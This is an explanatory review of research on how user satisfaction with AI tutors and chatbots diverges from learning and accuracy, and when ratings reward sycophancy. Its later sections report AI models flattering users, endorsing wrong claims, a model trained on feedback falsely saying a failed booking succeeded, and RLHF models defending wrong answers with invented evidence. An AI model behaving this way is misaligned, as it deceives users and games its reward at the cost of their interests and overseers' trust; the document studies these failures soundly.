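### Why a smooth lesson feels effective

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this with 149 physics students at Harvard. Every student had a lecture on one topic and an active class on another, and the researchers randomly assigned which topic was taught which way. In the lecture, an experienced instructor explained the material and solved example problems while the students filled in the answers. In the active class, the students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solutions. Both classes used the same handouts, slides and solutions.

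At the end of each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test. Compared with lectures, the active classes raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations and lowered the feeling of learning by 0.56. An average student from an active class would therefore have scored higher than about 68% of the lecture group, but rated their own learning lower than about 71% of that group did.

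Replacing the active class with a lecture improved students' ratings but reduced their learning. The evidence for this is unusually good because the study used random assignment and identical materials.

The main explanation is fluency, the ease with which people take something in. When a good lecturer solves a problem, every step seems obvious, and students mistake the ease of following it for the ability to do it themselves. Students who attempt the problem first get stuck and find out what they don't understand. They take the struggle as a sign that the lesson isn't working, although the effort helps them learn. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion.

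Deslauriers and colleagues also found that students who perceived their instructor as fluent felt they had learned more, whichever kind of class they were in. But they measured fluency by asking whether the instructor was "effective at teaching", and a student who feels she has learned a lot will naturally say yes. In a cleaner test, which they cite, students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent speaker or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Students who watched the poor speaker expected to remember less, but they remembered just as much.

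Knowing the subject seems to help students judge how much they have learned. Among students who already knew more physics, the feeling of learning predicted test scores better. Younger or weaker pupils, whom schools often most want to help with a tutor, may therefore judge their own learning less accurately than Harvard students.

Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report, in *College students often don't know when they're learning*, that students who feel they are learning from a star lecturer will have forgotten the material an hour later, but his experiment doesn't show that because the students took the test straight after class. It also covered only two classes, and students' attitudes can change. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining these results. By the end, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, though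 there was no comparison group.

An AI tutor can resemble a polished lecture, by writing out a tidy solution, or the active class, by making the pupil try first.

### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared these two kinds of AI tutor in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes, a tutor called GPT Base, or a tutor called GPT Tutor.

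Both tutors used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but with different instructions. GPT Base received the problem and instructions to help the student solve it and follow the student's requests carefully. GPT Tutor also received the correct solution and a list of common mistakes with advice on handling them. Its instructions were to ask students for their own work, give small hints and never reveal the full solution.

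*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, gives the scores and describes what pupils believed about them. In the table, each AI group's score is the books-only average plus the estimated effect of that group's tutor.

| | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
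| How much pupils thought they had learned | Baseline | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| How well pupils thought they did in the exam | Baseline | No clear difference | Slightly better |
| How useful pupils found the practice | Baseline | No clear difference | More useful |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points, though the true drop could be anywhere from about one to ten points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had almost no effect on exam scores, and is unlikely to have raised them by more than about two points.

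The pupils' ratings were partly right. They found practice with GPT Tutor more useful than practice with GPT Base, and GPT Tutor was the better of the two. But they also found it more useful than books and notes, and thought they had done better in the exam after using it, when they had not. A school that relied on its pupils' opinions would have chosen the better AI tutor but wrongly believed that using it was better than having no AI tutor.

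Pupils who used GPT Base learned less but did not notice. This was not strictly a reversal, because they did not rate their learning higher than the other pupils did. When asked how much exam time they would give up for AI help, they offered about two minutes more than the books-only group.

Pupils' messages to GPT Base suggest why learning fell. They mostly copied in the question or asked for the answer, and "What is the answer?" was the most common request. A system that gives away answers can please its users without helping them. Bastani and colleagues put that request to GPT Base ten times for each problem, and it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered pupils' practice scores, but errors in its reasoning had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam questions. Pupils who had studied a faulty method would probably have repeated it in the exam, so they more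 likely copied the answer without working through it.

Current models would rarely get such problems wrong, which would raise practice scores further, but the effect on learning is less clear. For problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 points, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from either no loss or the average loss.

Only the pupils who used GPT Base learned less than those who practised without AI, although FutureEd, an education policy publisher, summarised the experiment as showing this of pupils who studied with AI in general. The experiment also cannot show which safeguard protected GPT Tutor's users, because the researchers added the correct solutions and the ban on revealing them at the same time.

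### An AI tutor that students liked and learned from

Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller, who had worked on the 2019 lecture experiment, ran a trial of an AI tutor at Harvard in autumn 2023 and published it in 2025. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), 194 students learned one topic in an active class and another from the tutor, and their group determined which came first. They averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. They gained about twice as much with the tutor, which implies a starting score of around 2.8.

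Students also reported more engagement and motivation with the tutor. The article reports that learning doubled and engagement was significantly higher, but the headline mistakenly states that engagement doubled.

KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes how Kestin built the tutor, PS2 Pal. He gave it the correct solutions and the feedback he had planned to give in class. He also told it to keep its messages to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try each problem first.

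| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor | PS2 Pal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the correct solutions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revealed the answer | On request | Not in full | Step by step, after encouraging an attempt |
| Used for | Practice after a lesson | Practice after a lesson | First lesson on a topic |
| Alternative | Books and notes | Books and notes | Active class with an instructor |
| Effect on later test | Lower scores | No clear effect | Higher scores |

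The rule about answers probably explains much of the difference between GPT Base and the other two. It can't explain why students learned more with PS2 Pal while GPT Tutor had no clear effect, since both tutors had the solutions and encouraged students to think. PS2 Pal taught a whole lesson at the student's own pace, whereas GPT Tutor helped with practice after a teacher had covered the topic, so it may have had less to add. The students differed too. Kestin's were Harvard undergraduates who used the tutor at set times, supervised over Zoom. Pupils working alone at home might not persist.

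Effort lowers ratings mainly when it leaves students lost, which may explain why students enjoyed a tutor that made them work when the students in 2019 had disliked working. Many of the 2019 complaints were about problems that a private tutor can fix. Ten of the 17 students interviewed had worried that nobody would correct their mistakes, and 14 had disliked the interruptions as the class switched between group work and feedback. A tutor can help a student who gets stuck at once, without waiting for the rest of the class. Deslauriers and colleagues had predicted that nearly all students would prefer one-to-one tutoring from an expert to their usual lectures.

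As with Canada's AI Answers, good averages on both measures don't show that the two are correlated, so the students who liked PS2 Pal most may not have learned the most from it. According to the Gazette, the Harvard survey also covered engagement, enjoyment and motivation, and an engaged student can still misjudge how much she has learned.

### Other comparisons of ratings with learning

The wider evidence on AI tutoring is mixed. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* summarises four randomised trials, all with substantial learning gains. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 participants working on mathematics problems hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but its gains did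 not differ significantly from those of the human-hint group. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found no overall effect of language models on learning in two laboratory experiments. Their further analyses suggested that the effect depends on how students use the models, which fits the Turkish results.

Few studies compare students' opinions of an AI tutor with a separate measure of skill. Those published in 2026 come from the training of teachers and doctors, and their results differ on whether higher opinions go with more or less skill.

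*GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* compared trainee chemistry teachers who prepared for class with generative AI and others who prepared by reading. The AI group ended with a better attitude to learning but designed worse lessons, according to markers using a rubric. This suggests that satisfaction and learning can move in opposite directions, but the researchers did not fully randomise the groups, and a better attitude to learning is not the same as satisfaction with a tool.

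*Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* reports that medical students in Sri Lanka rated tutor-led AI sessions at 3.9 out of 5 for overall satisfaction. Their median test score rose from 4 to 7, but so did the comparison group's. The tutor-guided group's average gain was slightly larger, which could be due to chance. As in the Berlin trial of Ada, the users' answers alone would have made the help look more effective than it was. Students who were satisfied with the sessions could still doubt the AI's answers, since trust in its accuracy received their lowest rating, 3.3.

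Surgical training gives a result closer to the 2019 lecture experiment. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies with 268 participants and found, with low certainty, that experts gave slightly higher marks for surgical skill to trainees taught by AI. Those trainees also reported more "extraneous cognitive load", meaning mental effort spent on things other than learning, such as working out a confusing display. Reducing that effort might improve both the experience and the learning.

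### How experts mark a tutor

A learning test shows whether pupils improved, but not what the tutor did well or badly. To find that out, experts score transcripts against a rubric. Accuracy is only one of the criteria, because a tutor can be completely accurate and still teach badly.

The pupil who added 1/2 to 1/3 and got 2/5 had added the top numbers together and then the bottom numbers. The table shows marks for three invented replies that a tutor might give him.

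| Criterion | "The answer is 5/6, because 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6." | "Not quite. Have another go!" | "You added the tops and the bottoms. Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the pupil's error | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves the answer for the pupil to find | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts useful thought | No | Hardly | Yes |

All three replies would pass an accuracy check. The third teaches best because the pupil can see for himself that his total is smaller than the 1/2 he started with. He would probably rate the first highest if he wanted to finish his homework. The second shows why a rubric needs more than a rule against giving answers, because a tutor can follow that rule without helping the pupil.

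Markers have to read the conversation as well as the single message, because a question that is ideal after a pupil's first mistake may frustrate him after his fifth, when he needs a worked example. Some criteria also require information that a transcript may not contain, such as whether the pupil had already learned about common denominators.

Even an excellent rubric score does not show that pupils learned more. GPT Tutor was instructed to ask for the pupil's work, explain mistakes and begin with the smallest useful hint, and those instructions would make a sensible rubric. If it mostly followed them, experts would rightly have marked it well above GPT Base. Yet the pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those with books and notes. A rubric measures whether the tutor did what experts believe helps, so its value depends on whether the experts are right and on what the pupils would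 have done without the tutor.

### Teachers check an AI tutor's messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the most detailed trial with all three kinds of measure. The trial tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics platform. It included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools and ran in May and June 2025.

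When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a pre-written hint about their mistake and others chatted with a tutor. The platform chose at random for each chat session whether a human wrote the tutor's messages or LearnLM drafted them. A human tutor read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
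|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The measured benefit of tutoring depends heavily on the choice of test. Human tutors beat hints by about 26 percentage points when pupils retried the same question straight away, but by less than five when they moved on to a new topic. As with the practice scores in Turkey, pupils did much better while they had help than they did afterwards.

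Pupils did 5.5 points better on the next topic after a LearnLM session than after one with a human tutor alone. The true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's. The team put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Because humans checked LearnLM's work, the trial can't show how pupils would have done with LearnLM alone.

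The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without change. When they later reviewed the 926 they had edited or replaced, they found no harmful content and five factual errors. The team reports an error rate of 0.1%, but that is a minimum, because the review did not cover the approved drafts, which may contain errors the tutors missed.

Few of the tutors' edits corrected factual errors. About 44% of the edits, or some 410 messages, adjusted the pace of the conversation, usually because LearnLM was asking more questions than the pupil would put up with. Another fifth changed the tone, for instance by removing emojis that seemed fake. A check of facts alone would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with LearnLM's messages, though experienced teachers altered a quarter of them.

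One tutor described LearnLM asking a child to explain a correct answer and the child replying, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" If the child understood, the extra question wasted his time, and the tutor was right to cut it. If he had guessed, explaining might have been the most useful part of the session, and cutting the question would have made him happier but taught him less. The trial did not compare edited drafts with the same drafts left unedited, so it is unclear how many of the 410 changes helped pupils learn and how many only kept them content. Keeping them content still has some value, because a pupil who gives up learns nothing more from the session.

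The student ratings add little evidence because only 27 pupils answered the survey. Those who had received tutoring rated the help at 3.9 out of 5, and those who had received hints rated it at 3.6. With so few replies, the difference could easily be due to chance. The LearnLM Team described the pupils as broadly satisfied and the tutoring as enjoyable, but 27 answers about whether the help was useful are weak support for those conclusions.

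The researchers also could not use the survey to compare LearnLM with the human tutors, because the same pupils had sessions of both kinds and the two looked identical on screen. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each session would have solved this. The platform already recorded how each pupil did on the next topic, so the researchers could then have checked whether pupils learned more from the sessions they liked.

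## When do satisfaction signals reward sycophancy?

User ratings reward sycophancy when people rate a wrong answer they wanted to hear above a correct one they didn't want to hear, and someone then uses those ratings to change the system. Experiments support the first condition fairly well, although mostly in personal advice rather than public services. The main evidence for the second comes from companies that trained chatbots on their users' reactions.

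### How people rate an AI that agrees with them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 leading language models endorsed what a user had done or was planning to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The models sometimes endorsed deception or law-breaking, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

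The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, because a relative increase can't be calculated for one of the datasets. That dataset consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. It included only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of endorsement was 0%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

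The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows the estimated effect of getting the sycophantic version, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

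| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

In relative terms, people's conviction that they were right rose by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and their willingness to make amends fell by 28%, 21% and 10%. They rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic version more and were more inclined to use it again. Warm and neutral wording gave much the same results, so a friendly tone does not explain the effect on their judgment.

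These experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral version, so they can't show whether people like agreement or dislike hearing that they are at fault. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as agreement. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right, so the sycophantic chatbot may sometimes have been correct to take the user's side.

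Unlike a personal dispute, such as an argument between flatmates, a question about benefit eligibility can usually be settled by checking published rules. The claimant also has a stronger reason to want the truth, since a wrong answer may cost her money. People might therefore reward agreement less when they ask about tax or benefits, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

Shaoshuai Meng raised a different objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a comment on the study in *Science*. According to Simanaitis (2026), who quotes the exchange in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people talk to each other in real life, where they flatter too. He also warned that making AI less sycophantic could make it seem less empathetic and so less appealing.

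In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right human comparison depends on the AI's role, and that users often expect one system to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. Their own comparison used outsiders with no stake in the dispute, and judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. Meng's objection matters less for a government chatbot, because its role is clearer. An official who let a claimant wrongly believe that his savings don't count would be failing at the job, even though a friend might do the same.

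Two other studies included the ordinary or neutral version that Cheng's experiments lacked. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one language model. Instructions made one version "objective", putting accuracy ahead of agreement, and two sycophantic, while the ordinary version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the more sycophantic version 8.7%.

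Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the four versions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time in tests. People seem to have rated the chatbot lower for disagreeing without rating it higher for flattery.

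The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so nobody in this study rated a wrong answer above a right one. The question about the four-day week has no right answer. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and the researchers could not separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and said which they would most want to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, whereas those who picked the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate three-week study, 1,364 people consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful, so its appeal did not wear off quickly.

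Another of the team's experiments suggests that people can distinguish emotional support from information if they rate each separately in a survey, whereas a single thumbs-up combines them. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot above the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives.

Thumbs ratings from everyday use also provide some evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that the AI might disempower people in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received more thumbs-up than usual. Disempowerment is broader than sycophancy, but the finding makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as artificial.

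### The GPT-4o update

User ratings can change a chatbot through training. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, and developers use a score, called a reward signal, to make some responses more likely in future and others less likely. Users rate only a few responses, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses users would like, and train the chatbot on those predictions.

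Ratings can also affect which version of an AI system the public gets, even if the system wasn't trained on them. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to different groups of users, compares the results, and may then release the version users liked better.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

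The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of people who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. The company released the update because of the users' ratings, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

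The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

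This may be the largest case so far of a change that raised ratings and lowered competence, but OpenAI published no figures for either. It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because the company made several changes at once. The evidence is firmer that ratings influenced the decision to release the model, since OpenAI admits that good ratings persuaded it to go ahead despite its own testers' doubts.

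OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in its first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not conclude that thumbs data are worthless. The later account notes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", which is plausible, because few people bother to complain about an answer that served them well.

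A thumbs-down may not mean that the answer was wrong. In the third trial of Canada's AI Answers, experts would probably have passed most of the answers that users disliked. A thumbs-down is a good reason to review the conversation, but training a model to avoid them is riskier, because agreeing with the user is one way to do so.

### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

Meta published the figures that OpenAI did not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses from Meta's chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users could attach to a message. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

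| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on ratings can go wrong, as the chatbot's goodbyes show. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned this pattern and began ending conversations for no reason. It repeatedly said goodbye to one user who was typing gibberish.

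The two versions trained for hearts also ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions. That may not matter much in casual chat, but a benefits chatbot that stopped asking about savings or working hours would give worse advice, and most of its users would not know it should have asked.

The Meta experiment comes closer to a documented reversal than the GPT-4o update does, but it isn't quite one. Another reward model, trained on paid annotators' preferences, produced the helpfulness score, and no expert checked whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The main visible change was a more cheerful tone, which is different from agreeing with users' mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that training for a rating can damage other qualities, but it is weaker evidence about sycophancy.

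Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so a tiny and probably untypical share of reactions shaped the whole chatbot's behaviour. The reward model also sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. That would matter for a government chatbot, which has to refuse some questions, such as those it has no reliable source for.

### Earlier experiments on training for approval

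Researchers had warned about this problem before either company encountered it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from which people had chosen the one they preferred. It scored each answer on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so their choices rewarded both agreement and truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

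In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages or write computer programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on human judgments. They then asked people to judge whether the output was correct, within three minutes for a passage and ten for a program.

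People approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but it was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually try.

The judges in that experiment had no reason to prefer any answer, and they earned more when they judged correctly. Training for approval can therefore produce convincing errors even if nobody wants to hear them. A user's hope for a certain answer is an additional source of error.

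Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, which resembles a public service, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.

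In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Averages over all users could easily obscure this. However, another language model played the users, and the researchers designed its feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that this behaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often.

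### Sycophancy that ratings did not cause

Research from 2026 complicates the simple account in which people reward flattery and models learn to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. Using three sets of human choices between answers, it takes the share of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracts the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

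| | Paid workers imagining they were the user (HH-RLHF) | Members of the public (Chatbot Arena) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| User's factual claim was valid | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| User's moral or personal claim was invalid | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

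Overall, people only weakly preferred agreement, and some of that preference was reasonable, since people should prefer an answer that confirms a true claim. But the members of the public, who were asking their own questions, preferred agreement most strongly when their moral or personal claims were invalid. Their preference for agreement also roughly doubled, from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. They most resemble the users of a public chatbot, although their two answers usually came from different models, which may have differed in ways other than agreement.

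Sycophancy can also appear before a model is trained on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

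Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reconciled this with the older view by distinguishing two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. The first is being swayed by a wrong claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", which models did after learning only from general text. The second is dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Models rarely did this at first, but did it more often after the later training stages, which include learning from example answers as well as from preferences.

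These findings don't rule out user ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the open models that Yang and colleagues tested learned from pairs of better and worse answers, not from the public's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers. But the findings do mean that an agency's chatbot can be sycophantic even if the agency has never used ratings, since a chatbot built on a commercial model starts with whatever sycophancy that model already has.

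Giving a chatbot information about the user can make it more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often. An agency that personalises its chatbot could therefore increase sycophancy without meaning to.

### When a wrong answer gets the better rating

An invented example shows when ratings favour a wrong answer. Suppose that the correct answer to a question is unwelcome, and that users like it 60% of the time. A wrong but welcome answer is liked 90% of the time by users who don't notice the error, and 10% of the time by those who do. If *p* is the share who notice, the average approval of the wrong answer is:

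90% × (1 − *p*) + 10% × *p* = 90% − 80% × *p*

The wrong answer wins if this is more than 60%, which happens when *p* is below 37.5%.

| Users who notice the error | Approval of the wrong answer | Approval of the correct answer | Better rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% | Wrong |
| 20% | 74% | 60% | Wrong |
| 37.5% | 60% | 60% | Neither |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | Correct |
| 100% | 10% | 60% | Correct |

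The threshold depends on all three approval rates. If *W* is the approval rate for an unnoticed wrong answer, *C* for a correct answer and *N* for a noticed wrong answer, the wrong answer gets higher approval on average when *p*, the chance that the user notices the error, is less than (*W* − *C*) / (*W* − *N*). A chatbot that breaks bad news kindly might raise *C* from 60% to 75%, which halves the threshold to about 19%. Users who want no particular answer like a correct answer as much as an unnoticed wrong one, so *C* equals *W* and the threshold is zero. The wrong answer then can't get higher approval on average, although its approval may be only slightly lower.

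The 10% figure assumes that people dislike an answer once they see it is wrong, but some may still like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users said they could no longer trust its feedback, but others welcomed its support and compared it to a technique in therapy. If 40% of users still liked a wrong answer after noticing the error, the threshold would rise from 37.5% to 60%.

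The effect on a whole service can be easy to miss. Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot and that the correct answer is unwelcome to 200 of them. An honest chatbot gives everyone the correct answer. It pleases 90% of the other 800 people and 60% of the 200, for a satisfaction score of 84%. A sycophantic chatbot gives the 200 the answer they want, and 10% of them notice that it is wrong. Its satisfaction score is 88.4%, but its accuracy is 80%, compared with 100% for the honest chatbot.

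*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of this for training. When training pushes a model only gently towards higher rewards, sycophancy increases if responses that endorse a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than responses that correct it. If approval is the reward, this is the comparison in the table. The increase also depends on the starting model, because training has very little to amplify if the model almost never endorses false beliefs.

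Stronger training can reward sycophancy even when wrong answers get less approval on average than correct ones, because it gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses. Suppose half the wrong answers are blatant, and 80% of users notice the error, while the other half are subtle, and only 10% notice. On average, 45% of users notice, so wrong answers get 54% approval, compared with 60% for the correct answer. But the subtle wrong answers get 82%, so a system that learns to give only those will earn more approval than an honest one.

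The share of people who notice errors can therefore change. In one of Wen's question-answering experiments, people withheld approval from 59% of wrong answers before the model's training and from 35% afterwards. With the approval rates in the example, that fall would be enough to make the rating favour wrong answers instead of correct ones.

### A claimant, a patient and a student

The example applies well to benefits claimants. A woman asks a chatbot whether she must declare money she has put aside for her daughter's wedding. Under the rules she must, but she doesn't know this and hopes the answer is no. If one in 20 people in her position would notice that "no" is wrong, that answer gets 86% approval. She may find out months later, when the benefits office asks for its money back, but she will already have rated the answer. New York's MyCity chatbot made the same kind of mistake.

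Worried patients are less predictable because they want different things. Someone who dreads hospital may hope to hear that chest pain is only a strained muscle. He is unlikely to notice a mistake while the pain is mild, and lay people in Shekar's experiment approved of most inaccurate medical answers. But another patient may want an urgent appointment and feel brushed off by correct advice to rest at home. The first patient's ratings would push a triage tool towards under-triage, and the second's would push it towards excessive caution.

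Many patients may have no preferred answer. Users of the Dutch triage app were about equally satisfied whether it told them to call a doctor or stay at home. If that is typical, ratings of triage tools mostly fail to penalise bad advice rather than reward it. The risk of rewarding bad advice is greater when a patient states a belief, such as "I'm sure it's just indigestion", because the tool can agree with it.

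A student who wants answers will welcome a full solution but not a hint. Even if the solution is accurate, he can't easily see what he has failed to learn. He is therefore likely to rate the solution higher, particularly if he rates each message as it arrives.

The Turkish experiment gives only partial support. Pupils did not notice that they had learned less with GPT Base, but they found it less useful than GPT Tutor, which withheld full solutions. GPT Base's frequent wrong answers may have annoyed them, and they were rating the practice as a whole. Nobody has shown that pupils would still prefer GPT Tutor if both were always accurate.

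### Four conditions

Ratings are most likely to reward sycophancy when errors are hard to notice, users want a particular answer, they give their rating early, and the ratings influence how the system behaves. A question about opening hours does not meet the first condition, because users can easily check the answer. Many questions do not meet the second. Someone who asks which form to use rarely has a preference, so recommending the wrong one would not improve the chatbot's rating.

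The timing of feedback matters because people notice more errors as the consequences appear. *RLHS* (2025) tested this by training AI advisers on feedback that evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the advice. Compared with training on immediate feedback, this made the advice significantly more useful and kept satisfaction high. Real outcomes are harder to obtain than simulated ones because some mistakes take years to surface.

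The last condition separates a misleading rating from a harmful one. If an agency only displays a chatbot's ratings on a dashboard and doesn't change the chatbot, the ratings can't make it more sycophantic. For example, the survey results that the IRS never looked at could not push its collection chatbot towards pleasing people.

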